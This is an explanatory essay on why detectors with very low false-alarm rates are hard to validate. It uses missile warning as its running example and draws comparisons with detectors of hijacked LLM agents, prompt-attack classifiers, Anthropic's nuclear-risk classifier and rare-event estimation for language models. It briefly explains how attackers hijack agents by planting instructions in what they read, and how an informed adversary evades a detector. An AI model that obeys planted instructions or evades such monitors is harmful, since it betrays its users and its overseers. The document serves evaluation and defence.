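AI agents carry out tasks by calling tools such as email and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors that look for signs of hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls.

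One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the others. When attacks are rare, most of its alarms would be false even if the data didn't change. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, 7.6% of its alarms would be real, and if 0.1% were hijacked, 0.4% would be. Its likelihood ratio is only about 4, so in the running example about one alarm in 400,000 would be real.

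The detector's false-positive rate depended on the mix of harmless sessions. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those designed to look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were suspicious-looking. A missile-warning system faces the same problem when another country tests more missiles.

Unfamiliar tools had a larger effect. The researchers hid the tools' names, so the detectors received names that were absent from their training data. On familiar tools, a detector that used the sequence of tool calls had outperformed a simpler one, with a false-positive rate of 4.5%. When every tool was unfamiliar, that rate rose to 74% and the detector ranked sessions worse than the simpler one, because it had not been trained to handle unknown names. A version trained with some names randomly replaced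 by "unknown" kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7% throughout. Engineers can therefore prepare a detector for a kind of unfamiliarity they foresee.

Another detector comes closest to the strict thresholds of missile warning. On familiar types of task, it had an AUROC of 0.998 and a false-positive rate of about 0.1% (one false alarm in 825 harmless sessions). The researchers then trained it five times, each time leaving out one type of task and testing on it. In three of the five tests, the false-positive rate rose to 4.6%, 4.9% and 10.6%, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain because the original rate is based on a single false alarm. In the other two, the detector caught only 35% and 62% of attacks, although the threshold was meant to catch 80%. Its AUROC stayed above 0.9 in all five tests, so it still ranked attacks above harmless sessions well, but the threshold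 no longer gave reliable results.

Every detector trained on the first set of agent records did about as well as guessing on a second set. One of them, a text classifier, had an AUROC of 0.999 on the first set. A language model had generated those records, and the classifier had picked up traces of how they were made. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training records but in only 5% of the hijacked ones. The pictures of faces that Singh and colleagues used had a similar flaw, because differences in file compression were enough to separate the real ones from the AI-generated ones. A missile detector trained on real benign events and simulated attacks could likewise learn to recognise traces of the simulator rather than signs of an attack.

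General-purpose language models performed better when the data changed. Two of them, given instructions but no training on either set, reached an AUROC of about 0.93 on the second set. But one model flagged 17% of harmless sessions. The researchers converted its results to a 2% attack rate, at which fewer than 10% of its alarms would be real.

Checking references in scientific papers raises the same difficulty. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested whether AI models could spot invented or incorrect references. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of them but also flagged 41% of correct ones. If 2% of references are bad, which the researchers consider realistic, only 4% of its flags would be right. For the best of the independent checkers, about 16% would be right.

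GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 76% on papers published after its training data ended. The rate less than doubled, but only because it started so high. On a bell curve, this rise is a shift of about 0.93 standard deviations. The same shift would multiply a rate of 6 in 100 million by about a hundred.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not flag recent papers more often, although they may have seen those papers in training. Opus 4.7's false-positive rate on the main set of references was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Kim and colleagues attributed such changes to drift in the online service that ran the models. They also found that rewording the prompt could change a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. A warning centre could avoid both problems by running its own fixed copy of a model with a fixed prompt, but it would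 have to measure the rate again after every update.

### Small targets in infrared images

Detecting small, faint objects in infrared images is a closer physical comparison. Researchers train neural networks to mark the pixels that belong to a target, such as a distant aircraft, and usually report the false-alarm rate per million pixels. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* that this rate measures the area of false detections rather than their number, so one large false target can count for more than several small ones.

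They also criticise the usual practice of training and testing on the same collection of images, because it doesn't show how a network would perform on other collections. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a survey, makes the same criticism. *RDANet* (2026), which introduces a network of that name, includes tests both within one collection and across collections. The table shows results on IRSTD-1k for networks trained on other images from that collection and for the same designs trained on a different collection, NUAA-SIRST.

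| Network | False pixels per million, trained on the same collection | Trained on the other collection | Targets found, same collection | Targets found, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNANet | 17.6 | 125.9 | 92% | 86% |
| MSHNet | 8.9 | 61.6 | 93% | 86% |
| RPCANet | 8.7 | 315.7 | 88% | 88% |
| MSDANet | 11.4 | 101.3 | 94% | 88% |
| RDANet | 7.7 | 60.2 | 94% | 91% |

False-alarm rates rose by a factor of 7 to 37, while the share of targets found fell by at most seven percentage points. A buyer who looked only at hit rates would think the networks had adapted well. RPCANet found the same share of targets in both tests but marked 37 times as many false pixels.

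The increase was smaller in the other direction. Networks trained on IRSTD-1k and tested on NUAA-SIRST marked between 2.5 and 12 times as many false pixels as networks trained on NUAA-SIRST, except for MSHNet, which marked slightly fewer. The amount of training data probably explains part of the difference, since IRSTD-1k has 1,001 images and NUAA-SIRST has only 427.

Suppose a camera takes one picture of 512 by 512 pixels every second and a typical false target covers 20 pixels. At these rates, RDANet, the best network in the table, would raise about 8,700 false alarms a day if trained on similar images and about 68,000 if trained on the other collection. If false targets covered 10 pixels, both figures would double.

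Any warning system would filter these detections before passing any to an officer. A rocket moves along a predictable path for minutes, so software can discard any detection that doesn't recur along such a path in successive pictures. To reduce false alarms to the running example's 1,622 events a year, the filter would have to let through only about one in 2,000 false detections from familiar images and one in 15,000 from unfamiliar ones. Background features that stay put or drift slowly, such as the edge of a cloud, may cause false detections in many consecutive pictures, so the filter can't count each picture as independent evidence.

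In other respects, the comparison probably makes missile warning look worse than it is. A rocket plume is far brighter than most targets in these collections. Researchers also choose difficult images, while a satellite spends much of its time looking at easy ones. The increase in false alarms from one collection to another is therefore more informative than the number in any one collection.

Training on more varied images doesn't remove the problem. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, trained 16 existing networks on two image collections and tested them on a third, IRSTD-1k. The networks marked between 74 and 163 false pixels per million. An older hand-designed filter, which needs no training, marked 54, but it found only 65% of targets, while the networks found 79% to 88%.

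The researchers traced most of the difference between collections to the arrangement of edges and textures in the images, and they designed a network to depend less on it. The new design recovered much of the loss, cutting false pixels to about 40 per million while finding 87% to 90% of targets. But the researchers developed and tested the method on the same three public collections, so it may perform worse on a new sensor.

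The camera can change as well as the scene. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) trained drone detectors on several collections of thermal video. For one detector, 3% of detections were false on its own collection, and the same share were false on recordings from Hamburg made with other cameras. But on a collection that displayed heat in false colours, it missed almost every drone, and 98% of its few detections were false.

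Two of the cameras filmed the same flights, which partly separates the effect of the camera from that of the scene. A detector trained on the first camera's video worked almost as well on the second's, but one trained on the second's did much worse on the first's. In one recording, the contrast changed abruptly, apparently because the camera automatically rescaled its brightness, and the detector lost a drone that was still visible. Lenhard and colleagues note that most public collections don't document such processing and that nobody can undo it afterwards. The operator of a warning satellite does at least know how its own cameras process images.

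### The sepsis alarm

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alarm in Epic's patient-record software, warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The alarm went off for 18% of patients but caught only 33% of those with sepsis, and 12% of its alarms were for patients who had sepsis. Some of the gap in AUROC may come from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. This makes little difference to a hospital that relies on the alarm, because staff need it to detect the condition as they treat it.

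The alarm rate could also change quickly at a single site. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) found that the start of the pandemic raised the share of patients who set off the alarm on a given day from 9% to 21% within weeks, with no change to the software. Many of these patients were very ill, so not all the additional alarms were false.

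Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health-news site STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. This is sensible advice for a hospital, which can collect enough cases to follow it. The Michigan records alone contained more than 2,500 cases of sepsis, so staff there could retrain the model and check whether it had improved. A missile-warning centre can collect local benign events, but it has no attacks to include in the training or test data.

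### Resetting the threshold

An engineer might reply that data from missile sensors are much more stable than data from chatbot users. The physics of rockets and sunlight is the same every year, and the operators know their own equipment and have decades of recordings. If the scores for benign events do drift, the operators can reset the threshold.

A change of scene and camera need not make false detections more common. One drone detector's share of false detections stayed at 3% after such a change, although it missed more drones on the new recordings (64% instead of 54%). Missile warning also has an advantage over most uses of AI, because engineers soon learn the correct label for a benign event. If no warhead has landed an hour after an alarm, the alarm was almost certainly false. Engineers can therefore keep measuring the false-positive rate, although the number of events limits how low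 a rate they can measure.

In the prompt study, Tehabsim and colleagues corrected the false-positive rates by setting new thresholds on real users' prompts. The rates on other real prompts were then close to 5% or below, but the detectors missed more attacks. The table shows the results for a simple classifier trained on each model's internal signals.

| Language model | False-positive rate with the old threshold | Attacks caught, old threshold | Attacks caught, new threshold |
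|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 20% | 95% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 12% | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral | 17% | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 16% | 77% | 40% |

The detector was no worse at recognising attacks than before, but its high hit rate had depended on a threshold that was too low for real prompts.

The researchers also tried to catch some of the missed attacks by adding similar examples to one detector's comparison data. On one model, this raised the share caught in the targeted group from almost zero to 100%, but the average for the other groups fell from 79% to 73%. On another model, both rates fell. Missile-warning engineers who added one type of simulated attack to their training data would have to test all the other types again.

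In the running example, too, raising the threshold to restore the false-positive rate lowers the hit rate. If benign scores drift up by half a standard deviation and attack scores don't, the hit rate falls from 90% to 78%. After a drift of one standard deviation, it would fall to 61%. The drop in false positives would be much easier to see than the missed attacks, which only simulations could reveal.

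Resetting the threshold is harder when nobody knows which events are benign. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions to set a threshold at which the detector raised as many alarms as before the change. This reduced one detector's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%, still above the original 19%. But keeping the number of alarms constant doesn't help much if most of them are now false. With attacks at 2%, the sequence detector caught only 12–27% of them after the reset.

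Engineers also have to notice the drift. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, discuss software that compares recent data with the training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds its own threshold. The software repeats nearly the same test on overlapping data, so its false-alarm rate is hard to predict. In the paper's experiments, a common method of setting the threshold produced false-alarm rates orders of magnitude below the intended limit. Rates that low make the software slow to detect real changes.

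Recent data will also differ from the training data in harmless ways. Images from a single night differ from a training set that includes both day and night, so a simple test for changes in the data would raise a false alarm every evening. Cobb and Van Looveren recommend specifying which changes the test should allow for. For a satellite, these would include the seasons and the angle of the sun, but engineers could still overlook a rare alignment like the one that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

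These repairs take time, and a crisis may change the data faster than engineers can make them. Armed forces move, hold exercises and fire missiles in unusual places, and operators may switch sensors to modes they rarely use. In the running example, a crisis that made an attack a hundred times more likely would raise the share of alarms that are real from 90% to 99.9% if the benign scores stayed the same. If the benign scores also drifted up by one standard deviation, the share would fall from 90% to about 86%.

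## Testing: how much evidence a very low error rate needs

After setting a threshold, engineers still have to show that the false-positive rate is low enough. The direct way is to run the detector on many benign events and count the false alarms. At the 1979 rate of 1,622 events a year, the American system would have examined about 107,000 events since 1960. Testing the detector in the running example this way requires about 400 times as many.

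### Counting events without an error

If the true false-positive rate is α, the chance that a detector examines n independent benign events without a false alarm is (1 − α)^n. When engineers see no false alarm, they can reject, with 95% confidence, any α that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − α)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of events they need:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α) ≈ 3/α

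The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small α, ln(1 − α) is about −α.

| False-positive rate to show | Benign events needed, with no false alarm | Time at 1,622 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 years |
| 2.6 in 10,000 (each of two independent sensors) | about 11,500 | 7 years |
| 7 in 100 million (a single detector) | about 44 million | 27,000 years |

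The last figure is three times the 9,000 years that the running example allows between false alarms. Multiplying by three works for any standard and any kind of event. If only 10% of alarms have to be real, the system may raise one false alarm about every 110 years, and showing that it meets this standard takes about 330 years without a false alarm. If attacks also come once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000, 33 years without a false alarm are enough, which is feasible.

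A single false alarm during the test increases the number of events needed from 3/α to about 4.7/α, or 69 million in the running example. Even a good detector can easily raise one. A detector that exactly met the standard would raise at least one false alarm in 95% of 27,000-year tests. To have a 90% chance of raising none, it would have to be about 28 times better than the standard requires.

### What a conformal threshold can promise

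Conformal methods set a threshold that comes with a guaranteed limit on false positives, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, use them to limit false accusations of writing with AI. Applied to missile warning, the method would compare each new event with n recorded benign ones:

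p = (1 + number of recorded events scoring at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

The alarm sounds if p is at or below the permitted rate α. The guarantee requires the events to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new benign event then has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher than all n recorded ones.

Since p is never smaller than 1/(n + 1), the method cannot raise an alarm when the permitted rate is lower than that. A 1% limit needs at least 99 recorded events, and a 0.1% limit needs 999. The running example needs about 14.6 million, or 9,000 years of records. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) uses a conformal threshold to detect manipulated images. When there are too few recorded cases, it sets the threshold to infinity, and the guarantee holds because the detector never raises an alarm.

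The method needs only 99 events for a 1% limit, compared with 299 in the table, because its guarantee is weaker. It limits only the average false-positive rate over all the sets of records that engineers might have collected. With 99 events, the threshold they actually set still has a 37% chance of a true rate above 1%. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, requires 95% confidence in the threshold itself, which takes 299 events. Deng used 150 normal images for each threshold, enough to support a limit no lower than 1.98% at that confidence.

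Exchangeability rules out the drift described in the previous section, as well as some ordinary features of warning data, such as the clustering of benign events. If a solar storm produces fifty unusual readings in one night, they are closer to one independent case than to fifty, so 44 million events could provide far less evidence than 44 million independent cases would.

The guarantee is also an average over kinds of event. If 1% of benign events are sunlight on clouds, a detector that raised a false alarm at every one of them, and at no other benign event, would meet a 1% limit on false alarms.

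Each time a system checks the same event, it has another chance to raise a false alarm. Mandap and colleagues calculate that if a system may inspect a document in twelve ways and splits a 1% limit equally among them, it needs 1,199 recorded documents instead of 99. Under the same rule, a missile detector that scored each event twelve times as it developed would need about 175 million recorded events. Their alternative compares the new event's highest score so far with the highest score each recorded event reached over its whole course. This brings the minimum back to 14.6 million but makes the threshold harder for a real attack to exceed.

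### A nuclear classifier with no false positives

Anthropic's test of a nuclear-risk classifier shows how much the number of cases matters. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the American nuclear stockpile, built the classifier to flag conversations seeking help with nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that in preliminary tests it detected 94.8% of harmful prompts, raised no false positives, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

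The company's page mentions only "hundreds" of synthetic test prompts, while FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300. Only benign prompts could have produced false positives, and the published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many benign prompts the test included. If every error was a missed harmful prompt, the 5.2% of harmful prompts that were missed make up 3.8% of all prompts. About 73% of the prompts would then be harmful and 27% benign, or about 81 benign prompts out of 300.

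The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, a result consistent at 95% confidence with a false-positive rate as high as 3.6%. If all 300 prompts had been benign and none had been flagged, the upper limit would still have been 1%. Suppose one nuclear-related conversation in 1,000 is harmful. The test result is consistent with a false-positive rate of 3.6%, at which fewer than 3% of the classifier's flags would be right, and with a rate of zero, at which all of them would be.

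Even the 3.6% figure holds only if the benign prompts were a fair sample of real ones and the developers had not tuned the classifier on them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, and the company refined the classifier over several rounds of feedback from the NNSA. If Anthropic reused prompts between rounds, the final result is weaker evidence than 81 fresh cases would be.

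When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the deployed classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together recognised these as harmless. Because a wrong flag leads only to a further check, the classifier is much more useful than its uncertain error rate suggests. But the international crisis had changed the benign cases in a way that a test on synthetic prompts had not revealed, and a crisis might do the same in missile warning.

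Anthropic could easily narrow the uncertainty. Showing a false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 benign conversations, and a chatbot with millions of users has more than enough, while missile warning has no comparable supply of benign cases to test on.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers took over flight controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

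Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined two shortcuts. One predicts a corrected program's failure rate from how the rate fell as programmers removed bugs. They fitted a trend to an earlier experiment in which removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

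The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two of three versions fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. The dependence was detectable because the programs failed fairly often. With very reliable programs, even a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, whether or not the programs were independent enough.

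The same problem affects the two-sensor rule in missile warning. Engineers can show in about seven years that each sensor has a false-positive rate below 2.6 in 10,000. To show that the sensors are independent enough, they must also show that the second responds to fewer than 2.6 in 10,000 of the first one's false alarms. This requires about 11,500 false alarms from the first sensor, which at one every 2.4 years again takes about 27,000 years. A second sensor makes the standard easier to meet but doesn't shorten the time needed to show, by observation alone, that the pair meets it.

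*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) addressed the same limits. A simple Bayesian calculation shows how little confidence a clean record justifies. If every possible rate of false alarms seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of another t years without a false alarm after T such years is T/(T + t). Forty years without one would make another forty only 50% likely, and 9,000 more only 0.4% likely. Anyone much more confident than that needs another reason to trust the system.

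According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

One exception in Butler and Finelli's analysis seems to fit missile warning. A flight-control computer may process ten inputs a second, but the American warning posts handled only about four events a day in 1979. A computer that tests each event in a tenth of a second can run through 44 million in 51 days, and the answers are easy to check because every event is known to be benign. But engineers lack 44 million different benign events that represent what the system will encounter.

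### Simulated events and extrapolated tails

Engineers could simulate the missing events, but the result would be reliable only if the simulator produced every cause of false alarms about as often as it really occurs. If it omitted a cause that sets off the alarm once in 500 years, the true false-positive rate would be at least 18 times the limit, however many simulated events the detector passed. Nobody would notice the omission from experience, because warning systems are less than a century old.

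Another approach is to fit a curve to the highest scores recorded so far and extend it to the threshold. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jones and colleagues did something similar in 2025 with Anthropic's Claude models. They used a small set of test prompts to estimate how often rare outputs would occur over a much larger set. Extrapolating is more efficient than waiting for rare outputs to occur, but it assumes that the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape beyond the data.

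The table shows how much that assumption matters by comparing three curves for benign scores, measured in standard deviations from the average. On all three, 1% of scores exceed 2.33 and 0.1% exceed 3.09. The threshold is 5.27, which gives the permitted rate of 7 in 100 million if the scores follow a bell curve.

| Shape of the tail | Scores above 4 expected in ten years | False-positive rate at the threshold | One false alarm in |
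|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.5 | 7 in 100 million | 9,000 years |
| Exponential (each further step removes the same share) | 1.0 | 1.4 in a million | 440 years |
| Power law (each doubling of the score removes the same share) | 2.0 | 1.3 in 100,000 | 47 years |

Ten years of records would contain about 16,000 events. If one scored above 4, engineers could hardly tell which curve was right, even though the curves' false-alarm rates differ by a factor of nearly 200. A company that extrapolates a chatbot's behaviour can soon compare its forecast with millions of real conversations, but the equivalent check in missile warning would take centuries.

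A rare lookalike such as the 1960 moonrise would not fit any of these curves.

### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling deliberately produces rare events too often and then corrects for having done so. If p is an event's real probability and q its probability in the simulation, each simulated false alarm counts as p/q of a real one:

false-positive rate = average of [1 if the alarm sounds, otherwise 0] × p/q

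Suppose one benign event in a million involves a particular alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. Engineers simulate only that alignment, and the detector raises an alarm in 20 of 100 trials. The alignment therefore adds 0.2 in a million to the false-positive rate, about three times the whole limit in the running example. With ordinary sampling, the engineers would have needed millions of events to find this fault.

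Dorman and colleagues used this method to estimate how often TinyStories, a small language model trained on children's stories, writes something very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cut a story off partway, had the model write a new ending, and kept or rejected the result in a way that favoured difficult text. They then reweighted the stories to correct for this bias.

The correction is possible because a language model computes the exact probability of every text it writes. For benign events in the sky, engineers have to get the probability p from another source. Orbital mechanics and weather records could give a fair estimate for an alignment of sun and cloud, but engineers have no comparable source for an unknown fault in a new computer. The corrected estimate also omits any event that nobody thought to simulate.

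In Parulekar and Liu's tests on small language models, importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as zero. A second method splits the model's internal signals into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns n examples into n² combinations. This method treats the parts as independent, although they were only uncorrelated, and it overestimated the rarest probabilities.

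Their own method, multilevel splitting, approaches the rare event in stages. Applied to a detector, it would start with simulated benign events, keep the highest-scoring tenth, and create variations of these that score at or above the same cutoff. It would then select the top tenth of the new set and repeat the process. After seven rounds, the remaining events would represent the highest-scoring one in 10 million benign events, although the computer might have handled only a few thousand at a time.

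The product of the seven fractions is accurate only if the variations occur in realistic proportions. Parulekar and Liu had to assume a distribution for the model's internal signals, and they traced some severe underestimates to places where the assumed distribution did not fit the tail. They found these errors by comparing the estimates with reference values, which a missile-warning engineer would not have.

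### Evidence from design

Engineers can also support a claim of a very low error rate by examining how a system works. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting with an explicit claim, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For example, engineers could claim that NORAD's computers never send out a missile count that differs from the one they received. NORAD added a check for such differences after the chip failure of June 1980. The check's logic is simple enough for engineers to inspect or prove correct without waiting for millions of messages.

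Such an argument is much harder to make for a neural network, because its developers did not write the rule it uses to recognise a launch. They can still prove things about the ordinary software around it, for example that no alert goes out unless both a satellite and a radar have reported a detection. That proof would not show whether the detections were of a real attack.

There is always some chance that the argument contains a mistake. For this reason, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain part of any safety case (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*). At very low error rates, doubt about the argument can outweigh everything else. Suppose experts are 99.9% sure of a proof that a detector never raises a false alarm, and that if the proof is wrong, the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000. For anyone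 relying on the detector, the chance of a false alarm at the next benign event is then 1 in a million. In the running example, the detector's first alarm would be about 38% likely to be real. For that figure to reach 90%, the experts would have to be 99.993% sure of the proof.

Design evidence is still the most promising of these routes because it can rule out whole classes of error at once, which leaves less to establish by testing. For instance, if a proof shows that false alarms can occur only when both sensors respond, engineers can concentrate their simulations on whatever might affect both.

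### When an adversary chooses the conditions

All the statistical methods estimate how often false alarms occur when nobody is trying to cause them. A detector could meet the limit of one false alarm in 9,000 years and still raise a false alarm every time it encounters a particular arrangement of harmless objects, if that arrangement arises naturally only once in 9,000 years. An adversary who discovered the arrangement could create it at any time. The adversary might be a saboteur, a country hoping to draw two others into a war, or a rival that wants officers to stop trusting their alarms.

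A test on 44 million natural events would probably include only a few examples of such an arrangement, and a smaller test would include none. A simulator that makes the arrangement realistically rare has the same weakness. A fitted tail describes scores that nobody has manipulated. In importance sampling, an adversary who deliberately creates the arrangement would raise p from one in many millions to nearly 1, and the correction p/q would be wrong by the same factor. A proof holds as long as the adversary cannot break its assumptions. For example, a proof about requiring two detections would fail if the adversary could alter the software that handles both sensors' data.

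Engineers can still use importance sampling or multilevel splitting to search for events that set off the alarm, without estimating how often those events occur, and fix each weakness they find. Even if a search finds none, an adversary with more time or a better idea may find one.

### Testing the hit rate

Engineers need far less evidence to establish the hit rate for launches. If a system detects 29 real launches out of 29, they can be 95% confident that its hit rate is above 90%. If it detects 299 out of 299, they can be equally confident that the rate is above 99%. Fewer launches are needed because the running example requires a hit rate of only 90%, whereas its false-positive rate has to be almost zero. The launches in the test must still resemble those the system will have to detect.

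The record is consistent with any hit rate from 0 to 100% for recognising that a launch is an attack. Even 10,000 simulated attacks may amount to a single test if they all come from one simulator. This uncertainty matters because the hit rate also affects how likely an alarm is to be real. If the detector in the running example recognised only 10% of real attacks instead of all of them, the chance that an alarm is real would fall from 90% to 47%.

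Anthropic's classifier has a milder form of this problem. It caught 94.8% of roughly 219 harmful prompts, which is consistent with a true hit rate between about 91% and 97%, but only for synthetic prompts. Anthropic also has some evidence from live use, where the classifier flagged harmful prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. Missile warning systems cannot safely be tested this way. In November 1979, simulated data accidentally reached NORAD's live screens, and fighters took off in response.

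An attacker may also design an attack to escape detection. On small photographs, the detector of Yun and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.9999 against one standard image manipulation method. The researchers then simulated an attacker who knew exactly how the detector and the classifier worked. With a permitted false-positive rate of 5%, this attacker fooled both on 77% to 79% of the images that the classifier had originally got right. Replacing the classifier with one trained to resist manipulation cut the attacker's success rate to about 7%.

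An attacker who could only query the original classifier, and did not try to evade the detector, succeeded about 2% of the time. The same detector therefore missed few attacks or most of them, depending on what the attacker knew. A country planning a missile attack would probably know less about the warning software than the strongest attacker in this experiment, unless it had stolen a copy.

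## The person who reads the alarm

Testing alone cannot show that an AI detector raises few enough false alarms, so governments promise to keep a "human in the loop", a person who judges each alarm before anyone acts on it. An officer knows that nuclear attacks almost never happen, and may doubt an alarm even when the detector reports high confidence. In terms of Bayes' rule, the officer would supply the base rate that the detector lacks. People do take base rates into account, but this often makes them miss real threats. A confident AI warning can also lead them to give the base rate less weight.

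### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, the Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the secret bunker that received the satellites' data. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz describe a howling siren and a screen flashing the word "launch".

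The satellites had entered service the year before. According to PBS, American satellites looked down on the whole Earth, while the Soviet ones were pointed at its edge, so that a missile would stand out against black space once it had risen five or ten miles. Sunlight reflected off clouds passes through much more air to reach a satellite at that angle, so it less often looks like a rocket. The design protected against ordinary reflections but not against that night's rare alignment of sun, satellite and missile fields. The Soviet Union apparently responded by putting more satellites into a different orbit, so that at least one would always have a glare-free view.

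Petrov judged the alarm false and did not report an attack, partly because it showed only a small number of missiles and he had repeatedly heard that an American attack would be massive. Another reason, according to Messmer (2025) in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, was that Petrov knew the system was new and relatively untested.

The argument from five missiles and the doubt about new equipment both lower the likelihood ratio. The doubt about equipment involves the base rate of equipment faults, but neither reason is about how often nuclear attacks happen.

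The missing prior makes a large difference to the chance that the alarm was real. Suppose the new system gave one false alarm a year and attacks come once in 1,000 years. Before anyone counted the missiles, that chance would have been about 0.1%. Relations were unusually bad that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September. If the odds of an attack were therefore a hundred times higher than usual, the chance would rise to about 9%. If a real attack was also ten times less likely than a malfunction to show up as five missiles, it would fall to about 1%.

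Petrov later called the decision a 50-50 guess at best. That is far above 1%, so Petrov either thought war was much more likely to begin with or gave the base rate little weight. The decision was still right, because someone who sees an even chance of an attack should not help to start a nuclear war. Petrov's high threshold for reporting an attack may have mattered more than the accuracy of the estimate.

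Petrov's argument that five missiles were too few for a real attack would not have worked for a false alarm that showed a massive one, as the simulation on NORAD's screens did in 1979. Officers dismissed that alarm because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. PBS suggests that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches in 1983, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles. But Petrov was not the last check, and Soviet commanders might also have hesitated to start a war based on a warning from a new system.

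### Searching for something that is almost never there

Petrov had to judge an alarm that had already sounded. Officers may also have to spot a threat that the software has missed or ranked low, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

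Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted test mammograms into the daily work of a screening service, where very few women have cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same mammograms in a set where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

Psychologists have disagreed about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect mostly disappeared in a simple task when people could correct their last answer, which suggested that they had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. Wolfe and colleagues then used more realistic pictures of luggage, and the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. False alarms fell as misses rose, so the searchers had mainly become more reluctant to report a target.

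The searchers had raised their threshold for reporting a target as targets became rarer. Under signal detection theory, this is the right adjustment when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. But the best threshold also depends on how bad each error is, and missing a missile is far worse than taking an unnecessary second look. Officers can learn from experience how rare attacks are, but not how bad a miss would be, because no officer has ever missed an attack.

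The 1% rate in Wolfe's experiment is about 16,000 times the base rate in the running example, so the miss rate for a missile attack could be much higher than 30%. But instruments draw warning officers' attention to a launch, so they don't have to find it in a cluttered picture. The experiments apply best to an officer who skims a long list of events that software has already marked as probably harmless.

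Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses afterwards. Airports go further and insert images of fictional weapons into real X-rays, which raises the base rate that screeners experience. A missile-warning centre would have to do this on a separate training display, because a simulated attack on NORAD's live display caused a false alarm in 1979.

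### False alarms that teach people to ignore real ones

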